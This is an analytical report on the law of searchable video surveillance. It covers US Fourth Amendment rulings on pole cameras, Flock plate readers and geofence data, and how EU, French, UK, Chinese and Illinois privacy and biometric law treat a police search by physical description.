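People who believe that someone may later search the footage might avoid a demonstration, a clinic or a friend with a criminal record. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It would be among the most serious harms of searchable video because it could affect even people whose footage nobody ever searches for.

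Police have given protesters grounds for concern. One search in Biddle's logs covered more than 17,000 Flock cameras and was for a "suspicious person at planned protest site". It was under the name of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, which said the search came from an intelligence centre that the bureau runs with another state department. The demonstration described above, which used cars with multi-coloured wheels as an example, was also about protesters. These cases are not evidence that anyone stayed away from a protest.

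The victims in the stalking cases did change their behaviour. Some of the women told The Washington Post that they had rearranged their lives or started driving relatives' cars. A sheriff's deputy in Wisconsin, whose plate a colleague had searched 16 times in one day, did not leave her house for a week. Eva Galperin of the EFF said that an abuser doesn't have to watch all the time, because the victim only has to believe that he could be watching at any moment. A chilling effect is supposed to work the same way, but these women feared a particular man. The deputy said she was scared to see the colleague, so the cameras were only part of her reason for staying in. We therefore can't infer from these cases how a typical protester responds to a camera on a lamp post.

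Measuring whether searchable video deters people from protests and meetings would require a comparison. Researchers could tell a random half of volunteers that police can search local video by description, then invite all of them to a lawful demonstration and count how many from each group attend. They could also compare the change in meeting attendance after a city installs such a system with the change in similar cities without one. Both designs would need to separate the effect of searchable video from that of the ordinary cameras, phones and police that protesters already face. Asking people whether cameras would deter them is cheaper but less reliable, because people often predict their own behaviour badly.

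## When does long-term camera surveillance need a warrant in the United States?

American police can usually film a public street, and look back through the recording, without asking a judge. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and officers generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Most legal disputes about cameras are over whether watching people in public counts as a search. The answer is fairly clear for one camera on a street, but judges disagree about citywide camera networks whose footage police can query. Several of the most important rulings date from 2026.

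### What counts as a search

Since *Katz v. United States*, a wiretapping case from 1967, courts have asked whether a person tried to keep something private and whether society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. If the answer to both is yes, a government intrusion is normally a search. A judge may issue a warrant only if police show probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, and describe specifically what they want to search.

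People usually can't claim a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they do in public. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, because anyone can see the car. The defendant objected that this reasoning would let the government watch any citizen it liked. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever made that possible.

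### How duration changed the argument

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days. Five justices ruled for Jones because attaching the device was a physical trespass. An overlapping group of five also thought that such long tracking invaded his privacy. Justice Samuel Alito's main reason was that following a car for weeks used to be so difficult and costly that police rarely did it, so people reasonably expected that nobody was cataloguing their every trip. This is close to what Stanley calls practical obscurity.

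*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made this view law for phone location records. Police had obtained records of the phone masts that a robbery suspect's phone used, which gave his rough location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". It stressed that a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police trace anyone's past movements without having picked a suspect in advance. The Court also called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

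*Carpenter* gave legal form to the aggregation argument, which holds that individually lawful observations can add up to a search. Critics usually object that nobody can say how many observations it takes, so an officer cannot know beforehand whether to ask for a warrant.

### Pole cameras and planes

Federal appeals courts applied these ideas to cameras in three cases. Each appeals court, or circuit, sets precedent only for its own group of states, so the law can differ across the country until the Supreme Court rules on the question.

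| Case | What police used | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Tuggle* (Seventh Circuit, 2021) | Three cameras on utility poles near a suspect's home | About 18 months | Not a search |
| *United States v. Moore-Bush* (First Circuit, 2022) | One pole camera facing a suspect's home | About 8 months | Judges split 3–3 on whether it was a search, but allowed the evidence |
| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (Fourth Circuit, 2021) | Planes photographing about 90% of the city once a second in daytime | Six months of flights, with images kept for 45 days | A search, by 8 votes to 7 |

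Agents in *Tuggle* could zoom and turn the cameras remotely, and recorded more than 100 apparent drug deliveries. The judges reasoned that Tuggle had put up no fence, that any passer-by could have seen the same things, and that the footage showed one place and did not track him elsewhere. They still called the 18 months of surveillance "concerning", and said in effect that any change to the rule should come from the Supreme Court or Congress.

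In *Moore-Bush*, three judges accepted the passer-by argument. The other three thought that no passer-by would stand outside a house for eight months and remember everything, and that watching the front of a home reveals who visits, when and how often. All six still let prosecutors use the footage. The three who considered the surveillance a search applied the good-faith exception, which admits evidence when officers reasonably relied on existing law. Here, that law was an earlier First Circuit decision allowing pole cameras.

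The Baltimore images were far less detailed. Each person was a dot, and the planes did not fly at night. But an analyst could follow a dot from a crime scene back to a house, then use cameras on the ground to identify the person. The majority held that the gaps at night did not make the program constitutional, because several days of tracks were enough to work out people's habits. Baltimore had stopped the flights before the ruling.

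Courts reach different results partly because judges read the word "whole" in *Carpenter* differently. A pole camera records one place for a very long time, while the planes recorded nearly every place for part of the day, which comes closer to the whole of someone's movements. Judges also disagree about whether to ask what an imaginary passer-by could see in any one moment or what he would actually notice and remember. Under the first test, the length of filming doesn't matter, even at 18 months, while under the second a few weeks may be too much. State courts can be stricter. In 2021 Colorado's supreme court held that police conducted a search when they filmed continuously for more than three months with a pole camera that could see over a privacy fence.

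Because the test in *Tuggle* focuses on coverage, the hypothetical camera in the previous section would probably pass. It shows nothing of the woman's life beyond one street, yet a week of its footage was enough to suggest her religion and her illness.

### Norfolk's plate readers

A network of fixed cameras falls somewhere between a single pole camera and aerial surveillance, and a case in Norfolk, Virginia, is testing where. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in 2024 over its Flock license plate readers, and Judge Mark Davis let the suit proceed in February 2025. According to EPIC's *Vehicle fingerprinting through pervasive camera surveillance likely violates Fourth Amendment, court finds*, he considered the alleged facts "notably similar" to those in *Carpenter*. The city's police chief had said it would be difficult to drive any distance without encountering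 a camera.

Davis ruled for the city on January 27, 2026, after both sides had gathered evidence. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) describes 176 cameras in 75 clusters across 66 square miles. In four and a half months they photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. The system read each full plate two or three times a day on average, which is far less than 101 phone locations a day. At that rate, the 21 days of data that it normally keeps under state law would contain roughly 40 to 60 sightings of each car.

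Davis accepted that the plaintiffs could sue over the photographs even though police had never looked up their plates. That matters because people whom police never charge rarely get a ruling on tracking, as most Fourth Amendment claims about it come from defendants trying to exclude evidence. He agreed that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but concluded that Norfolk's network did not yet reveal enough to violate the Constitution. His opinion covers only the functions Norfolk used, so it does not approve searches of video for people or the pattern searches that Flock is testing elsewhere.

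The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit in April with *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). Soyfer and Frommer, their lawyers, work for the Institute for Justice, the firm that compiled the list of plate-reader abuses. In a reply brief in the lower court, the Institute for Justice (2025) had argued that surveillance can invade privacy without capturing every movement, and that gaps between cameras do not matter if police can infer someone's habits from the sightings they have. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief supporting the appeal. According to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* page, they stress that the databases are connected to one another and hold data on many people who are not suspected of anything.

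The Guangzhou study supports part of this argument, since a handful of sightings was enough to single out most cars in its sample. But singling out a car is easier than learning how its driver lives, and two or three photographs a day at busy junctions will miss most of the places where a driver stops. The plaintiffs benefit most from the Baltimore decision being binding in the Fourth Circuit, but their main difficulty is that Baltimore's planes covered about 90% of the city, while Norfolk's cameras cover a very small share of its roads. The Institute for Justice (2026) still listed this suit and a second one, against San Jose, California, as active in August, and the Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

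### Two hours of phone data

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) on June 29, 2026, changed the appeal considerably. After a 2019 credit union robbery, police had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which is used to find out whose phones were in a given place. Google first supplied location data, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building. Officers chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, then chose three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

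Six justices agreed that this was a search, five of them in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count, but Kagan answered that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period. A single trip to an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be as private as a month of commuting. More importantly, police were picking their two hours from a database of everyone's movements, so taking only a short extract did not reduce their power. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit.

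Both sides of the camera debate can quote *Chatrie*. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie decision actually means for ALPR technology* argues that the ruling "unambiguously" supports the distinction between phones and plate readers, which record separate sightings on public roads. Kagan did distinguish *Knotts* because the police there had tracked a car only on public roads, while phone data also shows people inside buildings. But "unambiguously" is too strong, because her reasoning about databases fits a camera archive rather well. Police can search the archive for past sightings of anyone who happened to pass, at almost no cost.

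The decision also makes duration a less convenient dividing line. If looking someone up in a city's camera archive is a search, it may well be a search whether the footage covers an afternoon or a month. Judges who don't want to require a warrant for every query might rule that none of these queries is a search, or set a threshold based on how much of a city the cameras cover. *Chatrie* did not decide these questions for video.

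### Judges split over Flock

The first prominent ruling against Flock searches came a few months later, in Oklahoma. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that a deputy had looked up a car on the highway for no apparent reason except its California plate. The system returned a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill called the network "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and barred prosecutors from using the results. Rowe (2026), in *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment*, reports that Hill thought the case showed why courts may need to reconsider how older precedents apply to newer technology.

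In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected that reasoning in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis held that each record is a snapshot of a car on a public road at one moment, and that the cameras collect nothing about a driver who does not pass them. He declined to speculate about what Flock's system might be capable of in the future.

The number of sightings cannot explain these results. Hill excluded evidence after more than 50 in a month, while Davis found no violation with roughly 40 to 60 in three weeks. The Oklahoma records did cover several states, and the deputy had almost no reason to search them. But a bad reason should matter less legally than it appears to, because it affects whether a search was justified, not whether it counted as a search.

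Commentators disagree about which way the law is moving. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) argues that recent federal and state cases point towards plate readers being unconstitutional. A Flock spokesman said that Hill's ruling went against the overwhelming weight of authority. Older decisions support Flock, and Davis observed in January that courts had "almost uniformly" found no search in plate-reader cases. But most of those decisions came before *Chatrie*, so they are a poor guide to future rulings. Even before *Chatrie*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio had called the warrantless search of plate-reader databases a "close and difficult" question in *United States v. Sturdivant*.

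### Does the law lag behind?

In *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Matthew Cavedon and Bondank (2026) argue that Flock promised to read license plates, then built a system that can track dissenters, and that the law has not kept up. The history of these cases supports their argument. Police investigated the *Chatrie* robbery in 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled seven years later. By then Google had moved the location data onto users' phones and said it could no longer answer geofence warrants. While Norfolk residents have been in court over plate readers, Flock has advertised alerts for people in orange vests.

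Part of this delay arises because courts must decide on the facts as they are, without guessing at later capabilities, under a 2024 ruling that both Davis and Lewis followed. The rule is sensible because judges could otherwise ban things that never happen. But it also means that a city can add cameras and functions after a favourable decision, and somebody then has to bring a new case.

The government mainly argues that a camera in a public place records only what anyone standing there could see. Norfolk pointed out that its license plate readers photograph the outside of cars and don't follow people into buildings, and the federal government filed a statement supporting the city. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a similar point in *Chatrie*, although he agreed with the result. He asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two should invade their privacy when an officer could tail them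 for just as long without a warrant.

That question is fair when asked about one person on one afternoon, but much weaker when asked about a searchable archive, for the reasons given in the previous section. The difference between indoors and outdoors gives the government a better argument. Even if street cameras multiply until few gaps remain, they would not show which floor of a building somebody visited, whereas Google's data could.

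In his *Chatrie* dissent, Justice Alito warned against sweeping rulings on technology that changes quickly, and said that legislatures have the main responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation. He also complained that the majority's reasoning applies to any tool that gives police easy access to location data unavailable in an earlier age. If he is right, the decision also covers searchable camera networks, and his dissent may help people who challenge them. State retention limits and local approval rules, which later sections cover, can apply whether or not a judge finds that a search occurred.

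### Cameras that belong to someone else

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private camera owners. A bar owner can film the pavement and email a clip to a detective without a warrant, and owners often do. If the owner refuses, police need a subpoena, a warrant or another form of legal compulsion. Owners can also give police standing access to their cameras. Norfolk's police department has 176 cameras of its own and access to 43 Flock cameras whose private operators share their data voluntarily.

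A private party's search counts as a government search if the party acts as the government's "instrument or agent". Gorsuch cited this rule in *Chatrie* because police had compelled Google to go through its users' data. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* applies the rule to Flock, on the ground that cities contract with the company to run their cameras and to give police access. The argument is convincing for cameras that a city pays for, but much weaker for a camera that a shop bought to catch shoplifters, even if the shop later chose to help with a case.

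Project NOLA's face-recognition alerts to New Orleans police fall between these examples. A court would probably ask how far the police had encouraged or directed the scanning. The argument that the non-profit was a police agent would be reasonably strong for the period when officers relied on its app every day, and weaker for the unsolicited tips it sent after the department paused the alerts.

Companies held all the data in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but that alone did not exempt the searches from the Fourth Amendment. Ordinarily, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the numbers they dial. The Court refused to apply this "third-party doctrine" to phone location data, partly because nobody can live a normal life without producing it. Walking past shops with cameras could be just as unavoidable, and a pedestrian has not chosen to give the shop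 any information.

However, the U.S. Supreme Court also relied on the fact that Google's users treated their location history as a personal journal that they could consult and edit. Justice Gorsuch would have gone further and protected that history as the user's property. A passer-by has no comparable claim to a shop's recording and usually can't see, correct or delete it. Lawyers challenging police access to private cameras would therefore have to rely mainly on how much the combined footage reveals.

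### Four uses of the same cameras

It is well settled that an officer does not need a warrant to watch a single street camera live, because the officer could see the same things by standing on the corner. A warrant might be needed if the camera saw over a high fence or through a bedroom window. The law is less clear when software monitors hundreds of live feeds for matches to a description. The Norfolk opinion largely set aside the alerts that plate readers send for listed vehicles, so it gives little guidance on standing alerts for people.

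Federal law probably allows police to store 30 days of footage from one camera on an ordinary street without a warrant, since *Tuggle* allowed 18 months of recording outside a suspect's house. The law is less settled when the camera faces somebody's front door, because the First Circuit's judges divided evenly in *Moore-Bush* and some state courts give homes more protection. No appeals court appears to have decided whether it matters that officers can now search the footage by typing a sentence. The three *Moore-Bush* judges who considered the surveillance a Fourth Amendment search would probably say it does, because they were already worried about how easily officers could look back through the recording.

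The law is unsettled on whether police need a warrant for a free-text search across a whole city's cameras. Suppose an investigator searches every camera's footage for a man in a green jacket who left a bag at the station yesterday. This resembles a geofence search because it goes through records of many people to find who was in a certain place, but the records all come from public streets. If the investigator then collects a month of the man's sightings, the situation looks more like the Baltimore case, and the argument for requiring a warrant is strongest in the Fourth Circuit. Looking for a missing child might not require a warrant anywhere in the country, since an emergency can excuse police from getting one even when their conduct counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment.

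Software still often fails to link sightings of one person across outdoor cameras, so a city could argue that it needs no warrant because its system cannot reconstruct anybody's whole movements. This argument would be stronger for less accurate systems, even though their mistakes would fall on innocent people. One reply, from Kagan's opinion, is that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds.

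The law is least settled for pattern searches with no suspect, and a warrant for one could be hard to justify. In the earlier example of a search for cars that visited several shops, only 1% of the results belonged to shoplifters, and a 1% chance of guilt is far too low to justify arresting a driver or searching a car. Police might still show probable cause to search the database itself, because it very likely contains evidence about the thefts. The government made much the same argument for the geofence warrant.

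The judge would also have to limit what officers may examine. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the later stages of the *Chatrie* warrant invalid because officers chose whose data to examine. A prompt that asks software to pick out interesting drivers leaves even more to discretion. If police have no particular crime in mind and only want to see who behaves unusually, they could not get a warrant, because there is no offence for the evidence to prove. If the courts decide that this kind of monitoring is a search, police could therefore use it only in emergencies. Otherwise, the Fourth Amendment will do very little to restrain it.

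## Do data protection and biometric laws cover searches by description?

Suppose police search a week of recorded city video for "tall man, green coat, limp". The software has no face recognition and no list of names. It returns 50 clips. An officer picks out the man in one of them and may then ask for every other clip of him.

How strictly the law treats a search by description depends on three legal terms. Personal data is information about a person who can be identified. Biometric data is, roughly, a technical measurement of someone's body or behaviour, and biometric identification uses such measurements to establish who someone is. The footage is personal data under most privacy laws, so the search is usually regulated. Lawyers disagree mainly about the two biometric terms, which trigger stricter rules.

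### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies in the European Union. When police investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, through each country's legislation. Both define personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person, including someone who can be identified only indirectly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a case about a home security camera, the EU's Court of Justice held that a recognisable image of a person is personal data. The index doesn't name the man in the green coat, but police could find his name from his car or his front door. The clips of him are therefore personal data, and so is his embedding as long as somebody can link it to him.

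This part of the law is clear. Police need a national law that permits the processing and states its purpose, and the search must be necessary for that purpose. Their system must log each search so that a supervisor can establish who made it, when and why. These duties also protect the people in the other 49 clips.

The definition of biometric data is harder to meet. Under both laws, the data must come from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A coat is not a characteristic of the body. Height is a physical characteristic and a way of walking is at least a behavioural one, but neither usually identifies anyone uniquely.

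Some invented figures show why. Suppose one passer-by in 20 is a tall man, one in 100 limps and one in 50 wears a green coat, and that these features are independent. If 300,000 different people pass the cameras in a week, about 150 are tall men with a limp, and about three of those wear a green coat. The description comes close to singling out one man, but only because it includes his clothes.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued guidelines on video devices in 2020. Under them, using biometric templates to recognise a returning person is strictly regulated biometric processing, because the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Sorting people into categories, such as by age and sex for advertising, is not. By that reasoning, the typed search is probably not biometric, but a search for the same man's body on other cameras probably is,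 even if nobody knows his name.

A police lawyer could argue that the software is matching a person's coat rather than their face or body shape. This is hard to settle because the operator cannot easily tell which of these produced a match.

The limp raises a separate problem because the GDPR gives extra protection to several kinds of sensitive data, including data about health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and religion, as well as biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026), a report to the French parliament, gives the full list. The directive for police has a similar list and allows such data to be processed only when strictly necessary and with other safeguards in place.

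In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice treated a web page's mention of a woman's injured foot and medical leave as health data. The Board, however, says that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive, but becomes so if the operator processes it to deduce sensitive facts. A search for a limp falls between the two. The officer wants to find a man, not diagnose him, but the software has to pick out people by a sign of their health. Treating this as processing sensitive data seems safer to me, and the case for doing so would be stronger for a search that names a race or a political slogan.

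### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules for the software itself. Under the Act, data can count as biometric even if it does not allow unique identification, and the Act's introductory text mentions body shape, gait and posture alongside the face. A product without face recognition is therefore not automatically exempt.

The strictest rules, however, cover only "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with biometric data in a reference database. The typed search is fairly clearly outside this definition, because one side of the comparison is a sentence.

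The law is less clear when the officer selects the man and searches for his other appearances. The software then compares one body with many others, but an index of unnamed passers-by may not count as a reference database, and linking 40 clips of a stranger may not count as establishing his identity. The law's wording slightly favours this narrow reading. However, a broad reading that covers the search fits the law's purpose better, because one clear clip could be enough to identify the man in all 40.

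If the broad reading is right, police generally may not do this live in public places. The exceptions cover searches for particular missing people or victims of abduction or trafficking, searches for suspects in listed serious crimes, and responses to imminent threats to life or of terrorism. The Act permits later identification from recordings but treats it as high-risk. Police looking for a suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative one whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They don't need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime, and a witness's description might well count as such a fact.

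That authorisation rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duty to seek authorisation is in the third section. Another law firm, Cobalt, confirms that the new date covers systems for law enforcement.

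| AI Act rule | Bearing on the test case | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live remote biometric identification by police, with exceptions | Could cover a standing alert that recognises a particular man by his body or gait | 2 February 2025 |
| Most of the Act's general rules | Little direct effect on a search of recordings | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, including authorisation for later identification | Could cover the search for the man's other appearances | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

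The delay happened because the technical standards that would let companies show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first relevant standard, on quality management, did not come out until October 2026. The EU's stated aim was to ease compliance without lowering protection, but the delay means that for 16 months, police searching recorded video need only follow data protection law and national rules.

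The typed search might also be high-risk for other reasons. Annex III includes systems that use biometric data to infer sensitive or protected characteristics, and a limp can indicate a disability. It also includes software that police use to profile people during investigations. Profiling covers automated evaluation of a person's behaviour, location or movements, so a reconstruction of the man's week is more likely to count than a list of 50 clips. A provider could argue that its product only finds images and doesn't evaluate anyone. Courts haven't settled this, and they will have few occasions to rule on these duties before 2028.

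### France: recorded and live video

French law distinguishes more sharply between recorded and live video than between searches by face and searches by clothing. Midy reports that criminal investigators may run analysis software on recordings in response to a judicial request. Live analysis of cameras in public space is legal only as an experiment. Police looking for a robber could therefore probably run the test search on recordings, but they could not use the same description to set up a standing alert on live video.

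"Probably" is needed because the law behind these searches is old and was not written with free-text searches of whole crowds in mind. Article 230-20 of the code of criminal procedure permits software that helps investigators exploit and connect information about how crimes were committed, and the decree on its use dates from 2012.

The question became urgent in November 2023, when the news site Disclose alleged that French police had been using BriefCam's video analysis software secretly and illegally since 2015. Disclose also reported that more than a hundred towns had equipped their municipal police with such software. The allegations led to an inquiry by the data protection regulator, the CNIL, according to the official inspection report *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Cornet and Baudry, 2024). In *Intelligence artificielle et vidéosurveillance entre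 controverses et défis juridiques*, the French lawyers Conerardy and Estanol (2024) call "augmented" cameras, which use this kind of software, a legal grey area, in contrast to biometric cameras, which are banned in principle with a few exceptions.

The CNIL (2024) found no live use by the national police or gendarmerie. It accepted that they could analyse recordings for judicial investigations if they followed the code and declared the software to the regulator. Investigators must use this kind of matching software offline, according to The Connexion's *French councils ‘broke rules’ on smart camera surveillance of public*. The CNIL nevertheless put the Interior Ministry on formal notice to comply (*Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024*). It also ordered six towns to stop using software that automatically detects apparent offences such as illegal parking.

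The CNIL told an administrative court that Moirans, a small town near Grenoble, could lawfully use BriefCam on recordings under certain conditions. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) said this view rested on multiple errors of law and argued that a town has no power to conduct criminal investigations. In January 2025 the court ordered the town to stop using the software. The ruling does not prevent a national police detective from searching recordings, but it suggests that who runs a search can matter as much as what they type.

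### France's experiment with live analysis

In May 2023, before the Paris Olympics, France authorised live algorithmic analysis of video from public cameras and drones. Software could look for eight kinds of event:

- abandoned objects;
- weapons;
- people or vehicles going the wrong way;
- entry into a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movements;
- overcrowding;
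- fires.

A tall man in a green coat is not on the list, so a standing alert for him would be illegal even if European courts agreed that it was not biometric. This is quite a strong protection compared with a general ban on biometrics, because it limits what operators can ask for, regardless of how the software finds it.

The law also banned the use of biometric data, face recognition and automatic links to other databases. An alert could only draw attention to an event, and no decision about a person could be based on the alert alone. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use. Each approval lasted a month at most and could cover only sports, cultural and leisure events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Operators had to record who received the alerts and what they did about them.

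The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the scheme, with reservations about how the authorities should interpret it. Midy's report lists the safeguards that persuaded the constitutional court, including the fixed list of events, the one-month limit and the exclusion of crimes against property. Because the court approved a scheme with these limits, its decision is weak support for a wider one.

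The official evaluation, published in January 2025, described the benefit as "limited" but real. So many police were on the streets during the Games that automatic alerts could add little, and the evaluators could not test the software's full potential because of how the authorities deployed it. Staff were broadly satisfied, and the evaluators concluded that the experiment had not harmed civil liberties in its design or operation. In a later committee debate in the Assemblée nationale, a member said that the various evaluations had allowed no definitive conclusions. That seems fair, because an experiment with so many police present could not have shown much about how useful the software would be on an ordinary day.

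Parliament extended the experiment anyway, though its first attempt failed in April 2025, when the constitutional court struck out an extension that lawmakers had attached to a transport security bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The experiment had already expired by then, but a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it in March 2026 until 31 December 2027. Article 50 of a broad public-order law known as RIPOST, in the text that the Assemblée nationale adopted in July 2026, sets a later end date of 31 December 2030. The constitutional court upheld most of that law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026).

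The new version still allows only live detection of preset events, but it no longer needs an occasion such as a concert. The software can also monitor buildings and public places that are permanently at particular risk, from a list drawn up by the interior minister. In the text adopted in July, approval for such a place lasts as long as its camera permit, which runs for five years, longer than the experiment has left. La Quadrature du Net, in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), written after the ruling, describes approvals of up to three months that the authorities can renew for as long as the threat persists, and expects near-permanent surveillance in practice. The July text applies that three-month limit to places at risk because of exceptional circumstances. Either route could keep the software running for years, although the law is still formally an experiment.

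The group calls this a strategy of small steps. Supporters can correctly point out that the law's list of events has not grown and that its ban on face recognition remains. But individual approvals are harder to challenge than the law suggests. Opposition members of the Assemblée nationale cited a warning from the Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, that people could not in practice contest an approval through urgent court proceedings. The members wanted the authorities to publish each approval at least a month in advance.

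RIPOST also authorises something close to a pattern search, but only for vehicles. For three years, intelligence units of the police and gendarmerie may analyse licence plate records for movements that could reveal organised crime or vehicle theft. The software may not use photographs of the people in the cars, and a match cannot by itself justify action against anyone. The government does not have to publish the decree that sets the search criteria. None of this involves biometric data, so a law that regulated only biometrics would not cover it.

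Shops face a stricter rule than detectives. Midy's bill would have let them use software that detects suspicious movements live, without biometrics and with a prefect's approval. The committee that settled the final text of RIPOST left out an amendment that would have done the same. La Quadrature says many shops use such software anyway, although France's highest administrative court and the CNIL consider it illegal.

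### The United Kingdom

British police follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which put the EU directive into national law and kept its main definitions after Brexit. The clips of the man are personal data. The typed search is probably not biometric, but matching his body across cameras may be. If his limp counts as health data, the search is "sensitive processing", and without his consent police must show that it is strictly necessary and meets one of the additional conditions in the Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from the directive by removing the duty to log a justification each time somebody consults police data.

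Police and local councils in England and Wales must also have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. It requires a clear justification for face recognition and for systems that recognise "other biometric characteristics", which could include gait. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a court can take the breach into account.

In the leading case, *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. An officer who can search any camera for any typed description has even more discretion. But the software in *Bridges* measured the face of everyone who passed, and police could argue that searching for a coat is less intrusive.

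The Home Office opened a consultation in December 2025 on a new legal framework for face recognition and similar technologies. It asked whether the framework should cover all biometric technology, and software that analyses people's bodies and movements to infer what they are feeling or doing. The second category would certainly cover searches for someone "acting suspiciously" and could cover searches for a "limp", but it would not obviously cover searches for a "green coat". A law built on these categories could require police to get special permission to follow someone by their walk but not by their clothes.

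### China

China has two sets of rules from 2025 that are relevant to searches by description, plus a general privacy law from 2021. The Regulations on Public Security Video and Image Information Systems took effect on 1 April. They set out who may install cameras in public places, ban them from places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms, and allow police and other security bodies to obtain the footage for their official duties. They regulate the cameras and recordings, regardless of the software later used to search them.

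The measures on face recognition, in force since 1 June 2025, allow the equipment in public places only if it is necessary for public security and has a visible sign. They apply only to technology that identifies people by their faces, so they do not cover the test case.

The general law, the Personal Information Protection Law, is more relevant than either. It treats both biometric information and a person's movements as sensitive, and official guidance on standards lists gait as an example of biometric information. Including movements makes most of the European argument unnecessary, because a week of the man's sightings is a record of his movements whether the software recognised his coat, his walk or his face. Whoever handles sensitive information must have a specific purpose and sufficient need, and must assess the effect on the people concerned.

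These duties apply to state bodies too, but the police do not need consent to carry out their legal functions. If they break the rules, the law provides for a superior body or a data protection department to order a correction. The definition suits searchable video better than Europe's does, but the means of enforcing it against the police are much weaker.

### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known American biometric privacy law because people can sue under it without proving financial loss. It defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The definition does not include gait or body shape, and the Act expressly excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour.

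So "tall man, green coat, limp" is not biometric under Illinois law, which is the clearest of these laws on this point. The police would be exempt anyway, because the Act covers private entities and excludes government agencies, along with their contractors when they are working for the government.

A shop that ran the same search would face greater legal risk. Body-matching software often processes the face as well, so a shopper could argue that it had scanned their face geometry. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on the court. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical "face signatures" fall outside the Act if they cannot identify anyone. But some federal judges in Illinois have let claims go ahead without proof that the company had identified the person.

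A business can owe a person $1,000 in damages for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, but 10,000 shoppers could still claim $10 million at the negligent rate. A company could avoid this liability by blurring faces before the encoder receives the picture. It could also obtain written consent, but that is impractical for people walking past a camera.

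### The test case under each law

The table separates the typed search from the later search for the same man's body on other cameras ("matching").

| Law | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Biometric identification? | What follows for police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes (clear) | Typed search: probably not. Matching: probably (disputed) | Matters only as the purpose of using biometric data | Legal basis, necessity and logs; strict necessity if the limp is health data (disputed) |
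| EU AI Act | Yes (clear) | Likely if the software measures the body | Typed search: no (fairly clear). Matching: disputed | High-risk duties, if any, start in December 2027 |
| France | Yes (clear) | As in EU law | As in EU law | Recordings: allowed in a criminal investigation (scope disputed). Live alert: not allowed (clear) |
| United Kingdom | Yes (clear) | Typed search: probably not. Matching: disputed | No general statutory test | Data protection duties and regard to the camera code |
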